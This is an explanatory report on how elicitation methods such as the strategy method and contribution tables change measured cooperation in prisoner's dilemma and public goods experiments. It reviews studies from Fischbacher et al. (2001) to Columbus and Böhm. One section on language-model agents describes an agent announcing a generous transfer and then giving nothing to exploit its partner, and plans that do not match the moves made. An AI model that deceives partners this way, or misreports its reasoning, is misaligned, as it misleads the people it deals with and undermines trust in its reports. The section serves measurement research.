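# How the way players are asked changes measured cooperation in social dilemmas

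## Three ways of asking a player to choose

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if no one does. Overfishing is the usual textbook example. Economists and psychologists study social dilemmas by having people play small games for real money, in which a player can give something up so that others receive more. The researchers measure cooperation by how much the player gives up.

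That measure depends on the elicitation method, the procedure the experimenter uses to obtain the player's choice. Some experimenters ask for one choice, made without knowing the other player's move. Others ask for a response to each move the other player could make. Standard game theory gives no reason to expect more cooperation from either method, but in practice the amounts can differ. One explanation with experimental support is that the form of the question affects which social norm comes to mind. A related problem has turned up with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. How a model says it would play a game can differ from how it actually plays.

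### A game with ten euros

One game is enough to explain the methods. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two strangers each hold 10 euros. Each can transfer any part of that money to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever a player transfers. If T(own) is what a player gives and T(other) is what the partner gives, the player earns

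10 − T(own) + 2 × T(other).

Each euro given away costs the giver 1 euro and brings the partner 2. The player can't control T(other), and T(own) is only subtracted in the formula, so giving nothing always earns the player the most. If both players reason this way, they earn 10 euros each, whereas they would earn 20 each if both gave everything. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver earns 0 euros and the other earns 30, which are the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

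The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to give nothing, meaning that this is the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. In the classic prisoner's dilemma, a player either cooperates or doesn't. This version is called continuous because players can also choose amounts in between. That makes it useful here, since an experimenter can see whether someone gives 2 euros or 5 and ask why.

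### The simultaneous, direct-response and strategy methods

Under the simultaneous method, both players read the rules and each picks one transfer without knowing the other's. They don't have to choose at the same moment. The experimenter then combines the two transfers and pays both players by the formula. When choosing, each player can rely only on a belief about what the other will give. Experimenters often ask for that belief in a separate question and pay people more for accurate answers.

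In the direct-response method, the first player makes a transfer, the second sees it and responds with a transfer, and the experimenter pays both according to what they actually did. The second player doesn't have to guess what the first did, but the first still has to guess how the second will respond. Because the second player will see the transfer, the first has a reason to give that neither player has under the simultaneous method, which is that a generous transfer might prompt a generous response.

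With the strategy method, the second player answers before learning what the first player chose. In the ten-euro game, the second player gives eleven answers, stating how much to give in response to each whole-euro amount from 0 to 10. In games with many possible contribution levels, such a list is called a contribution table. The first player makes a single choice. The experimenter then looks up the second player's answer to that choice, carries it out and pays both players accordingly. Only one of the eleven answers affects anyone's payment, but the second player can't know in advance which one, and so has a reason to take each seriously.

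Payment is more awkward when everybody in an experiment does both tasks, because one player's table can only be applied to a fixed number from the other player. Columbus and Böhm solved this with a lottery. They drew one participant in 25 for payment, 44 people in all, and paid half of them for their single transfer and half for the table entry that matched their partner's single transfer. *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) describes the usual rule for games with larger groups: pick one member at random and apply that person's table to the average of the others' single contributions, which stand as made. Each table then counts with probability 1/n in a group of n, which is a decent incentive with three people but makes the question nearly hypothetical with 30.

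### Where the strategy method came from, and what it is for

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967, in an experiment on an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) recounts that Selten first let people play the game until they understood it. He then had them write complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. In most current experiments, people read the rules and fill in their answers without any practice, discussion or revision.

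Selten wanted to see players' strategies, which ordinary play conceals. In repeated games between two sellers, an observer sees only the moves, and a great many different pairs of strategies could have produced them, as a 1997 article by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich points out (reprinted in Mitzkewitz, 2018, *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*). Similarly, someone who gives 5 euros to a partner who gave 5 might match whatever a partner gives, or might give 5 to everybody. One round of play can't show which strategy the player is using, but a full table of the player's responses to each possible amount can.

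The strategy method is also practical because some situations rarely come up, and an experimenter who waits for them collects almost no data. Brandts and Charness give an example from an experiment by Charness and Rabin. A first player could either take a guaranteed 550 units for each player or pass the decision to a second player, who then chose between 750 for the first player with 375 for themselves, and 400 for each. Only five of the 66 first players passed, so direct response would have produced five answers from second players, whereas the strategy method produced 66.

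For research on cooperation, though, the main advantage of a table is that it separates a player's choices from their beliefs about the partner. Suppose a player in the ten-euro game gives 2 euros under the simultaneous method. The player may be stingy, or may be happy to match any partner but expect this one to give 2. A table distinguishes the two, because the matcher's answers rise with the partner's transfer while the stingy player's stay low throughout. An experimenter can then ask whether cooperation is low in some group because people are unwilling or because they are pessimistic about each other, which would need quite different remedies.

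### The equivalence claim

All of this relies on the equivalence claim, which is the assumption that a player who expects the other to give b should choose, under the simultaneous method, exactly the amount the player entered in the table for b. Gächter and Marino Fages write this as a(b) → c, where a is the player's table, b is the belief and c is the contribution.

The argument for this claim is that the entry at 4 takes effect only if the other player gives 4, so a sensible player fills it in as though the other had given 4. A player who makes a single choice while convinced that the other will give 4 has the same options with the same earnings, and so should make the same choice.

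The claim that players' tables predict what they give in the simultaneous game has a weaker and a stronger form, which are easy to confuse. The weaker form is that tables predict who gives more than whom, and the stronger is that they also predict how much each player gives. The weaker form may be enough for an experimenter who only wants to sort players into types, but not for one who wants to know how a player with a given belief would behave. Testing the stronger form requires comparing amounts. If a player expects a contribution of 2 euros, enters 2 euros in the table for that case, and then gives 5 in the simultaneous game, the table is wrong by 3 euros. A few such gaps could be due to carelessness, but if most are in the same direction, something about the method is probably causing them.

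One difficulty is that beliefs are rarely single numbers. A player who thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely has an average expectation of 5 but does not expect 5, so the table entry for 5 may not be a good guide to what this player will do. Any test of the claim has to reduce a range of expectations to one number, which introduces some error.

A deeper problem is that people may care about more than the money. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, argue that the strategy method and direct response are equivalent in monetary terms, but that a player can also have feelings about table entries that never take effect. Their example is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 50, the possible offers are 10 and 25,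 and the responder gets a satisfaction worth 5 from not having agreed to a low offer.

Under direct response, a responder who faces an actual offer of 10 accepts it, because accepting is worth 10 and refusing is worth 5. Under the strategy method, the same responder decides before knowing the offer, which will be low with probability p. Agreeing to both offers is worth 10p + 25(1 − p) on average. Agreeing only to the high offer is worth 5p + 30(1 − p), because committing to refuse the low offer brings a satisfaction worth 5 whichever offer comes. Agreeing only to the high offer is therefore worth more whenever p is below one half. So a responder who thinks a low offer unlikely can, without any mistake in reasoning, refuse it under the strategy method and accept it under direct response.

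That example assumes a particular motive, and a different motive could have the opposite effect. But it shows that the equivalence claim is about psychology, so experiments have to check it. Brandts and Charness mention two less formal worries. One is that answering hypothetical questions is too "cold" to resemble a real encounter. The other comes from the economist Alvin Roth, who observed that people who must submit an entire strategy have to think about each possible situation differently from people who can concentrate on the situations that arise.

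### Two norms that can pull apart

Columbus and Böhm proposed a more specific reason for the claim to fail, based on social norms. They use the definition that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives in *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. Her definition covers rules of behaviour for situations in which people's interests partly clash and partly coincide, such as a prisoner's dilemma. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to that type of situation, and would prefer to follow it as long as they hold two expectations. The first is that enough others follow the rule (the empirical expectation). The second is that enough others expect them to follow it (the normative expectation), though for some people this is sufficient only if they also believe those others might reward or punish them.

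Under this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody obeys it, because people may have stopped expecting each other to obey it. Following a norm is also different from being kind. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Bicchieri's norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, even more than cheating a cooperative partner, but may like being the only cooperator least. A purely altruistic player would accept being the only cooperator.

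Norms also depend on the situation, and small cues can bring a particular norm to mind. Bicchieri compares two anti-littering campaigns, one with posters along the Italian coast asking sailors not to pollute "your" sea, and one in Sweden that refers to "our" environment. Like the choice of pronoun, the layout of a decision screen might be such a cue.

Two norms plausibly apply to the ten-euro game. The fairness norm is the shared view that one should give half of one's endowment, here 5 euros, whatever the other player does. The reciprocity norm is the shared view that one should match what the other player gives. When the partner gives 5, both norms call for the same transfer. Here is what happens when the partner gives only 2:

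| The player gives | The player earns | The partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (keeping everything) | 14 | 8 |
| 2 (matching) | 12 | 12 |
| 5 (giving half) | 9 | 18 |

Matching costs the player 2 euros compared with giving nothing, and leaves both players with equal earnings. Giving half costs 5 euros, and the partner, who gave less, ends up with twice as much as the player. The difference between the player's earnings and the partner's is always 3 × (T(other) − T(own)), so matching always equalises earnings in this game. "Fairness" is therefore a slightly odd label for giving half, which is fair only in the sense that it divides the player's own starting money evenly.

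A player with low expectations therefore has to choose between the norms, and the elicitation method could affect which one they follow. Under the simultaneous method, the player decides how much of 10 euros to give, and half is the obvious division. In a contribution table, the other player's transfer appears next to every answer, so matching it is the obvious choice. If that is right, a player who expects the other to give 2 euros will tend to give more under the simultaneous method than in the table. Columbus and Böhm report this pattern, along with evidence that people's view of the proper transfer shifts with the method. The norms also differ when the expected transfer is above 5 euros, where matching is more generous than giving half. But Columbus and Böhm expected little difference between methods there, because they thought giving more than half would hardly seem less appropriate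 than giving exactly half.

### What a language model's "stated policy" can be

In these experiments, a language-model agent is a language model that receives the rules of a game and the history so far as text and replies with a move. Its observed play is the series of moves it makes during the game. Its stated policy is its description of what it will do, but researchers have applied that idea to quite different things.

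A stated policy can be a conditional rule, such as "give whatever the other player gave last time", written as a table, a paragraph or a computer program. To check it, an experimenter finds the situation that actually came up and compares the move the rule prescribes with the move the agent made. This check resembles the comparison between the strategy method and direct response more than it resembles the equivalence claim, because the agent is responding to a move it has seen and no belief is involved. The check also requires the agent to play for itself, turn by turn. In the study by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich, students wrote their strategies as programs that then competed in tournaments, so the play could differ from the stated policy only through a programming error.

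A private plan is text the agent writes before a move and the other players never see. It typically names one intended move, such as "I will give 5 this round", and covers no other case. The plan can't mislead the other players, so if the agent then gives 0, the more likely explanations are that it didn't follow the plan or that the plan had little to do with how it chose the move.

Other players see public announcements before they choose, so announcements can change what they do. In the ten-euro game, an agent that announces 10 and gives 0 earns 30 euros if its partner believes it and gives 10, compared with 20 if it keeps its promise. A mismatch between announcement and move can therefore be a profitable lie. An agent that plans to give 0 might announce 10 and then give 0, so that its move matches its plan but contradicts its announcement. A single figure for how often agents "say one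 thing and do another" is hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports which kind of statement it covers.

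## Contribution tables in the public goods game

Economists have mostly used contribution tables in public goods games, where several players can pay into a common pot that benefits all of them equally. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) introduced the standard version. In earlier public goods experiments, people had contributed more than purely selfish players would, and contributions had fallen over the rounds. One possible explanation was that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Other researchers had inferred this from how people played, but Fischbacher and colleagues asked people directly.

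### The 2001 experiment

In their game, four players each hold 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared project. If g is a player's own contribution and G is the total from all four players, the player earns

20 − g + 0.4 × G.

A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back, for a net loss of 0.6. The other three players also get 0.4 each, so the group receives 1.6 tokens for every token contributed. Everyone finishes with 20 tokens if nobody contributes, and with 32 if everyone contributes everything. As in the ten-euro game, a player always earns the most by contributing nothing.

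The participants were 44 first-year students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics, in 11 groups of four. Before making any decisions, they read the rules and answered all ten control questions correctly. They had as much time as they wanted. They knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. They earned 27.6 Swiss francs on average, about $21 at the time.

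Each student made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. The first was the unconditional contribution, a single number of tokens from 0 to 20, which is the simultaneous method. For the second, the student filled in a contribution table, stating how much to contribute for each average the other three might give. The table had 21 rows, one for each average from 0 to 20 tokens, rounded to whole numbers.

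After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to choose the group member whose table would count. In an example from the paper, the four members make unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die roll selects the fourth. The first three gave 6 on average, so the experimenters look up the fourth player's answer for 6 in the table. If that answer is 5, the fourth player contributes 5 tokens instead of 10. The pot then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, so the four earn 25.2, 23.2, 21.2 and 24.2 tokens.

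When a player's table is used, the others' contributions are already fixed, so giving more can't influence anybody. An unconditional contribution, however, raises the average that determines how much the fourth player, whose table is used, will give. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might therefore contribute something in the hope that the fourth player is a conditional cooperator, but this is likely to lose money. One extra token raises the average of the three unconditional contributions by a third of a token. Ignoring rounding, a fourth player who matches the average adds a third of a token, which is worth about 0.13 to the person who gave the extra one, well short of the 0.6 it cost. For the extra token to be profitable, the fourth player would have to give more than 4.5 additional tokens for each one-token rise in the average.

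### Conditional cooperators, free riders and the rest

Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the 44 tables by shape. Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with the others' average. Another 13, or 30%, were free riders, who entered zero in all 21 rows. Six students (14%) had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions roughly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens and then declined. Of the remaining three, one always gave a single token and two had tables with no obvious pattern.

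Here is roughly what such tables look like. The exact matcher and free rider columns follow from the definitions, while the numbers in the other two are invented to fit the paper's descriptions.

| Others' average | Exact matcher | Typical conditional cooperator | Hump-shaped | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
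| 20 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others, and only 11.9% of the entries in their tables exceeded the average they were responding to. The paper calls this a self-serving bias, but even a biased conditional cooperator gives up money. If the other three players give 10 tokens each, a player who contributes nothing earns 32 tokens, and one who matches them earns 26. Matching therefore costs 6 tokens, and the typical conditional cooperator in the table above, who contributes 7, gives up 4.2.

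These tables suggested why cooperation declines in repeated games. A group might have one free rider and three players who start by giving 10 tokens and then always match the average the other members gave in the previous round. Each of the three first sees two people giving 10 and one giving nothing, so they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. If they give only 80% of that average, their contributions fall faster, from 10 to 5.3, 2.8 and 1.5. Contributions fall because the players respond to each other, even though none of them has become less willing to cooperate. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that stable cooperation was very unlikely in anonymous groups, even with a majority of conditional cooperators.

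That prediction requires the tables to be stable. After the experiment, the students filled in another table with no money at stake, and the results were almost identical. This suggests that random error was small, but someone who misunderstood the game could give the same wrong answers twice. The sample was also small, so the true share of conditional cooperators among such students could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than 50%. Even so, the types have become a standard benchmark, and researchers now also apply them to language models.

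### Do the tables predict contributions?

Fischbacher and colleagues didn't ask the students what they expected others to give, so their data can't test the equivalence claim, but they do contain some hints. The free riders, whose tables were all zeros, made unconditional contributions of 2.0 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3, which suggests that a few gave a lot and most gave nothing. The conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, although the average across all 44 students was only 6.7. Since conditional cooperators mostly entered amounts at or below what the others gave, they should have given 8.4 only if they expected the others to give at least about that much. Either they overestimated what the others would give or they contributed more than their tables implied.

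To tell these apart, an experimenter has to ask for beliefs as well. Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, compared people's contribution tables with their actual contributions, in both a one-shot game and a repeated one. They call the procedure for collecting the actual contributions "direct response", but it is what this report calls the simultaneous method, because players chose without seeing the others' contributions.

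The results mostly supported the tables. People whose tables made them conditional cooperators also contributed more when they expected more from others, and free riders contributed systematically less than everyone else. Behaviour was rather consistent with the tables in the one-shot game and in the later rounds of the repeated game. Fischbacher and colleagues attributed the main inconsistencies, which came early in the repeated game, to strategic behaviour. A selfish player may well contribute at first to keep the conditional cooperators contributing, and then stop near the end. A table for a game played once can't capture that plan, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against the method.

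A second mismatch, harder to explain away, is that people gave more than the 2012 tables predicted from their beliefs, according to Columbus and Böhm. Conditional cooperators accounted for the whole gap. Free riders gave nothing in the one-shot game whatever they expected, as their tables predicted, but in the repeated game they gave somewhat more and responded to their beliefs. The gap was an incidental finding that the 2012 paper didn't explain, and Columbus and Böhm later attributed it to a change in which norm people follow.

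The two results are compatible because they concern different forms of the equivalence claim. The tables in the 2012 test predicted well who would give more than whom, but predicted less well how much conditional cooperators would give. Burlando and Guala (2002) had already found the same problem in *Conditional cooperation*, where their tables sorted people into types adequately but underestimated the contributions of conditional cooperators.

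However, the gap doesn't appear everywhere. Dariel (2013), in *Cooperation preferences and framing effects*, had 96 people at the University of Zurich fill in tables for a three-player game, then state a belief and make a single contribution in a new group. They didn't learn the results of the first task before starting the second. Dariel also varied how the 21 rows were displayed. One group saw them all at once in ascending order, as in the 2001 experiment. Another saw them all at once in a random order, and a third saw them in the same random order, one per screen.

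| Presentation of the rows | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Contribution minus the table's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, ascending | 39% | 36% | +0.2 tokens |
| All at once, random order | 43% | 30% | +1.4 tokens |
| One at a time, random order | 79% | 3% | +1.8 tokens |

With the standard presentation, people gave on average only 0.2 tokens more than their tables predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. The tables were exactly right for nearly half of them, and too high about as often as too low for the rest. This is good evidence that the tables predict the average contribution. It is weaker evidence against the gap among conditional cooperators, because only 13 of the 33 people were conditional cooperators and 12 were free riders, whose predicted contribution was always zero.

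Dariel also found that each extra token people expected from others made a deviation from the table about 3 percentage points more likely. This result can still fit a norm explanation in which the gap occurs at low expectations, because her measure counts deviations in either direction. On average, people contributed less than they expected from others, which left less room for large deviations when expectations were low. Dariel's own explanation is uncertainty. A player may be willing to give 15 tokens when partners are certain to give 15, but less willing when that is only a guess.

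The presentation changed how players were classified. When the rows appeared one at a time, only one person in 33 was a free rider, compared with 12 in 33 under the standard presentation, even though the payoffs were the same. Dariel found much more noise in the one-at-a-time tables, where people couldn't revise earlier answers. In 88% of them, contributions rose at some points and fell at others, compared with 30% under the standard presentation. Many people with such tables still count as conditional cooperators, because the classification only requires a clear upward trend. The standard presentation may well be the best of the three, as Dariel concludes, since it predicts behaviour best. But the measured share of free riders depends on the presentation, so experimenters can't treat it as a fixed fact about the population.

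### Tables for computer players

A rising table is evidence that people will pay to cooperate with others who cooperate only if they know that contributing costs them money. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested whether people know this by having them play with computers. Contributing still costs the player money, but no other person benefits. Someone who understands the game therefore has no reason to contribute, whether they care about their own earnings or about a fair outcome for others.

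People still divided into the same types when they played with computers. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, even though they had answered control questions. The conditional cooperators also misunderstood the game more often than the free riders. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West concluded that apparent differences in generosity may be differences in understanding.

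This study and an earlier one with computers had samples of only 72 and 40 people, and both had to compare their results with tables that other people had filled in for human partners. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, fixed both problems by having 845 people at the University of Lausanne each fill in one table for human partners and one for computers, with the same payoffs as in the 2001 experiment. The instructions explained that each computer would contribute a random amount and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Participants also had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer.

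| | Human partners | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution across the table | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Exact matchers | 10% | 8% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of the participants were conditional cooperators with humans and free riders with computers, which is what a considered preference for fairness would produce. Another 65% were conditional cooperators with both, and 9% gave nothing to either. This test is strict, because people who gave computers half as much as humans would still be counted in the 65%, but most people's tables didn't differ that much. Contributions to computers were 89% as large as those to humans, and about a quarter of those who gave anything to humans gave exactly the same 21 answers for the computers.

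The numbers already in the table also affected the results. Some participants saw tables filled with zeros and others saw tables filled with 20s, and all could change the numbers freely. Of the 64 people who started with zeros, 19 were free riders when playing with the computers, compared with one of the 64 who started with 20s. A selfish player who understood the game should have entered zeros either way. However, 58% of those who started with zeros replaced them with rising contributions when playing with the computers, so laziness about changing the defaults explains only part of the result.

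One weakness is that mistakes cost participants little money. Each monetary unit was worth 4 or 5 Swiss centimes, so contributing an average of 6 units to the computers cost a participant 14 to 18 centimes. Some people may not have thought very hard about such a small loss. But low stakes can't explain why the answers rose so regularly with the computers' contributions, and the stakes were just as low in the tables for playing with humans.

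These people may have mistaken the game for one in which the most profitable contribution depends on what others do. In a stag hunt, for example, a hunter gains by joining the hunt only if enough others join. Someone who believes that the public goods game works like this may match the others purely out of self-interest. Cooperation could then decline because people learn that contributing is unprofitable, which is a different explanation from the one given in 2001. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) reports an experiment that varied whether people could see their own earnings and whether they could respond to others' contributions. Showing people their earnings caused the greatest decline, with or without information about the others.

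The table may also cause anchoring. Each row shows one number and has a blank for another, so people who are unsure what to do may enter something close to the number they see. A third possibility is that people who match others in everyday life do the same with computers out of habit, without asking whether anyone benefits. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept this possibility but argue that it wouldn't support the usual interpretation. If habits can mislead people playing with computers, they could also mislead people in a one-shot laboratory game with strangers, which is also an unnatural situation. They respond similarly to the suggestion that participants secretly believed the computers were people, arguing that participants who distrust the instructions might equally suspect that their human partners are computers.

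This is a good argument against treating a rising table as proof of a considered preference for fairness. It matters less to researchers who study norms, since a habit of matching others is part of what they want to explain. Tables can also still predict behaviour, because someone who misunderstands the game in the same way twice will behave consistently. Confusion alone doesn't explain why conditional cooperators gave more than their tables predicted in the 2012 test. A player who wrongly believes that matching is the most profitable strategy and expects the others to give 4 should give 4 under both methods. Confusion could produce the gap only if it depended on how the experimenter asks the question. For example, the rows of the table might prompt confused players to match, while the single question leaves them to pick some other number.

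### Replies to the confusion objection

If confusion causes rising tables, removing it should flatten them. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang and colleagues tried to remove confusion by requiring participants to answer every question in a quiz about the incentives correctly before playing. Afterwards, only 2.5% of people in one study and 4% in the other failed the researchers' own test of understanding. The researchers concluded that confusion wasn't an important cause of cooperation.

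Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, citing Wang and colleagues' own data. In the second study, 74% of participants wrongly answered the comprehension question from the 2016 computer study, even after passing the quiz. The question was whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because contributing zero always earns the player the most. Wang and colleagues considered this question not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. They had instead asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had contributed 30 units in total.

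Strømland and colleagues argue that someone who understands the game should get both right. They suggest that some players may wrongly think their own choice can affect the others' choices in the same round. A simpler problem with relying on Wang and colleagues' question is that a player can know that zero is best when the others give 30 without realising that it is best in every other case, and a contribution table covers 21 cases. Some participants may just have been confused by the abstract wording of the 2016 question. But in Wang and colleagues' data, participants playing with computers also contributed more when the computers did, which is difficult to attribute to wording.

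Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers to the 2016 question and player type, but with 72 people they had little chance of detecting one. Strømland and colleagues point to a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong, despite having passed a quiz. In that study, the mix of player types differed substantially between those who understood and those who didn't. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so the low rate of misunderstanding can't be credited to the longer quiz.

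Granulo and colleagues, in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told players which strategy was best for themselves and which was best for the group. They also concluded that confusion can't explain the pattern of contributions. Telling players the answer is a better remedy for confusion than a quiz, since nobody has to work it out. But a player who reads what is best for the group could take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants to see.

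The standard game also makes selfish players' mistakes look like generosity, because the selfish choice is to contribute nothing and they can only err by giving more. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) adapted the tables to a wider range of games to see what conditional cooperators do when the incentives change. They concluded that compliance with a social norm explained people's tables better than confusion, a dislike of inequality or the pleasure of giving. If they are right, the computer experiments imply that many people keep following the norm even when no other person can benefit.

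## Transfers in one prisoner's dilemma asked two ways

Columbus and Böhm tested whether the gap found among conditional cooperators in 2012 also appeared in the ten-euro game. Participants transferred an average of 5.94 euros when asked for a single amount. The same participants' tables predicted an average of only 4.72 euros, based on the transfer each person expected from their partner.

### From a belief to a table entry

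The participants came from a German online survey panel, representative of the country for age and gender. Of the 1,468 people who started the survey, 1,088 finished. Their average age was 45, 86% didn't know the game, and 91% had never taken part in a study that used such a game. This group was much broader than the 44 Zurich students of 2001, but Columbus and Böhm don't mention a quiz to check that people understood the rules.

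Everyone first stated a belief about their partner's transfer, then chose a single transfer of their own, and finally filled in the table.

For the belief, each person set two sliders to the lowest and highest transfers they expected. If the partner's actual transfer fell inside that interval, the bonus in euros was

10 − (highest − lowest),

and otherwise it was zero. An interval from 2 to 5 would pay 7 euros if it turned out to be right. An interval from 0 to 10 can't be wrong, but it pays nothing. The screen showed the possible bonus as people moved the sliders, and a lottery picked one person in 50 to be paid for this task. The rule rewards people for choosing the range they find most likely and for keeping it narrow if they are fairly sure.

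The comparison requires a single number for each person's belief, so Columbus and Böhm took the midpoint of the interval and rounded it to a whole euro. For someone who expected 2 to 5 euros, the midpoint is 3.5, which rounds to 4. If this person entered 3 in their table for a partner who gives 4, and their single transfer was 5, they gave 2 euros more than predicted. If the equivalence claim is correct, these differences should average about zero.

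### A gap of 1.22 euros

They averaged 1.22 euros across the 986 people in the comparison, far more than chance would be likely to produce (t = 11.27). Columbus and Böhm don't say why the other 102 people are missing.

The correlation between the two amounts was 0.47, so the tables account for about 22% of the variation in single transfers. This modestly supports the claim that tables predict which people give more. The tables underestimated how much people gave by about an eighth of the endowment.

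On average, people also gave 1.43 euros more in their single transfers than the 4.51 euros they expected to get. The expected amount was close to the 4.72 euros in the tables, as one would see if people roughly matched their partners.

The gap depended on the type of player, which Columbus and Böhm judged from the shape of the table.

| Type | Participants | Single transfer minus table entry |
|---|---|---|
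| Conditional cooperators | 616 (57%) | 1.24 euros |
| Free riders | 57 (5%) | 0.09 euros |
| Unclassified | 415 (38%) | 1.43 euros |

A free rider's table contains only zeros, so the 0.09 is the average amount free riders gave when asked for one amount. That is 9 cents, not significantly more than nothing. In the abstract, Columbus and Böhm attribute the whole gap to conditional cooperators with low expectations, but the gap was slightly larger among the unclassified players. They acknowledge in the text that these players behaved much like conditional cooperators, and suggest that a single table may classify people imperfectly. That seems likely, since 38% of an inexperienced sample fit neither type.

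The data came from an experiment Columbus had run for another purpose, and Columbus and Böhm's analysis was exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to these tests in advance. The original experiment had also varied the description of the game, calling it a "Community Game" for some people and a "Stock Exchange Game" for others, and some read a line stressing that the players' interests conflicted or coincided. *Supplementary Materials for Norm Shifts Under the Strategy Method* reports that the gap barely changes with any of these descriptions, or after adjusting for age, gender, education and experience, so the result is solid for this sample, though its cause remains open.

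### Where the gap appears

If people switch from giving half to matching when they fill in a table, the gap should depend on how much they expect the other player to give. Below, the second column shows the gaps from the supplement, and the last column shows the difference between the two norms at each belief up to 5.

| Belief (euros) | Single transfer minus table entry | Significant? | Half the endowment minus belief |
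|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | Yes | 5 |
| 1 | 1.70 | No | 4 |
| 2 | 2.08 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | 2.43 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 1.80 | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | 2.07 | Yes | 0 |
| 6 | 0.02 | No | – |
| 7 | 0.44 | No | – |
| 8 | −0.51 | In one of two tests | – |
| 9 | −0.67 | No | – |
| 10 | 0.06 | No | – |

The main paper cites these figures while discussing conditional cooperators, though the supplement doesn't label them as covering only that group. The paper also gives the gap as significant for beliefs of 2 to 5 euros, whereas the supplement includes 0 as well. To explain the lack of an effect at low beliefs, Columbus and Böhm suggest that people who expect almost nothing from a partner may not believe that others follow the fairness norm, and so don't feel bound by it. But the gap was about as large among people who expected 0 euros as among those who expected 2. It was nearly as large among those who expected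 1, and probably misses significance there because few people were in that group.

The norm explanation fits the results above 5 euros well, since Columbus and Böhm expected little difference between the methods there and found little. It fits much less well below that. The norms are furthest apart at 0 and agree at 5, so the gap between the methods should shrink over that range, but it stays close to 2 euros throughout. At 5, where the explanation predicts no difference, the gap is 2.07 euros. In the regression for conditional cooperators, the gap at 5 is 1.35 euros, which is smaller but still well above zero.

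Some people may have aimed to give more than half. Combining the figures for the types gives an average single transfer of about 6.6 euros among conditional cooperators, which is more than anyone would give under the fairness norm. People may also enter somewhat less in the table than their partner's transfer, as most of the Zurich students did, whereas a single question doesn't show them a partner's transfer to undercut.

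The people recorded at 5 may also have been a mixed group, since they include both those confident of an even split and those who had no idea and entered a range of 0 to 10. The drop in the gap between beliefs of 5 and 6 is suspicious for the same reason. If table entries rose by about 60 cents between those beliefs, as they did on average for conditional cooperators, people who expected 6 euros gave about 1.40 euros less than people who expected 5. It is hard to think of a norm that would produce that difference.

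Columbus and Böhm found that conditional cooperators' table entries rose roughly linearly with belief, by 62 cents per euro, while their single transfers followed a cubic curve, steep at both ends and nearly flat in the middle. Going by the significant terms alone, moving from a belief of 3 to a belief of 7 raises the table entry by about 2.50 euros and the single transfer by about 50 cents. So people with middling expectations made similar single transfers whether they were a little pessimistic or a little optimistic, as they would if many had a fixed amount in mind.

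That fixed amount seems to have been 5 euros for some of them. Transfers of exactly 5 were more common as single choices than in the tables (p = .037). This is the most direct evidence for the fairness norm in Study 1, but it isn't strong. The p-value is unimpressive for an exploratory analysis of nearly a thousand people, and someone might also pick 5 without thinking about fairness. Columbus and Böhm add that transfers equal to the person's belief were more common in the tables, but they report no figures. The norm explanation therefore depends heavily on their second study, in which they asked people directly what was appropriate.

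### The table always came second

By the time people filled in the table, they had thought about the game for longer, and some may have realised that giving always lowered their own payoff. Others may have felt that they had already given enough. Either could make the transfers in the table lower than the single transfer, even if the norm had not changed.

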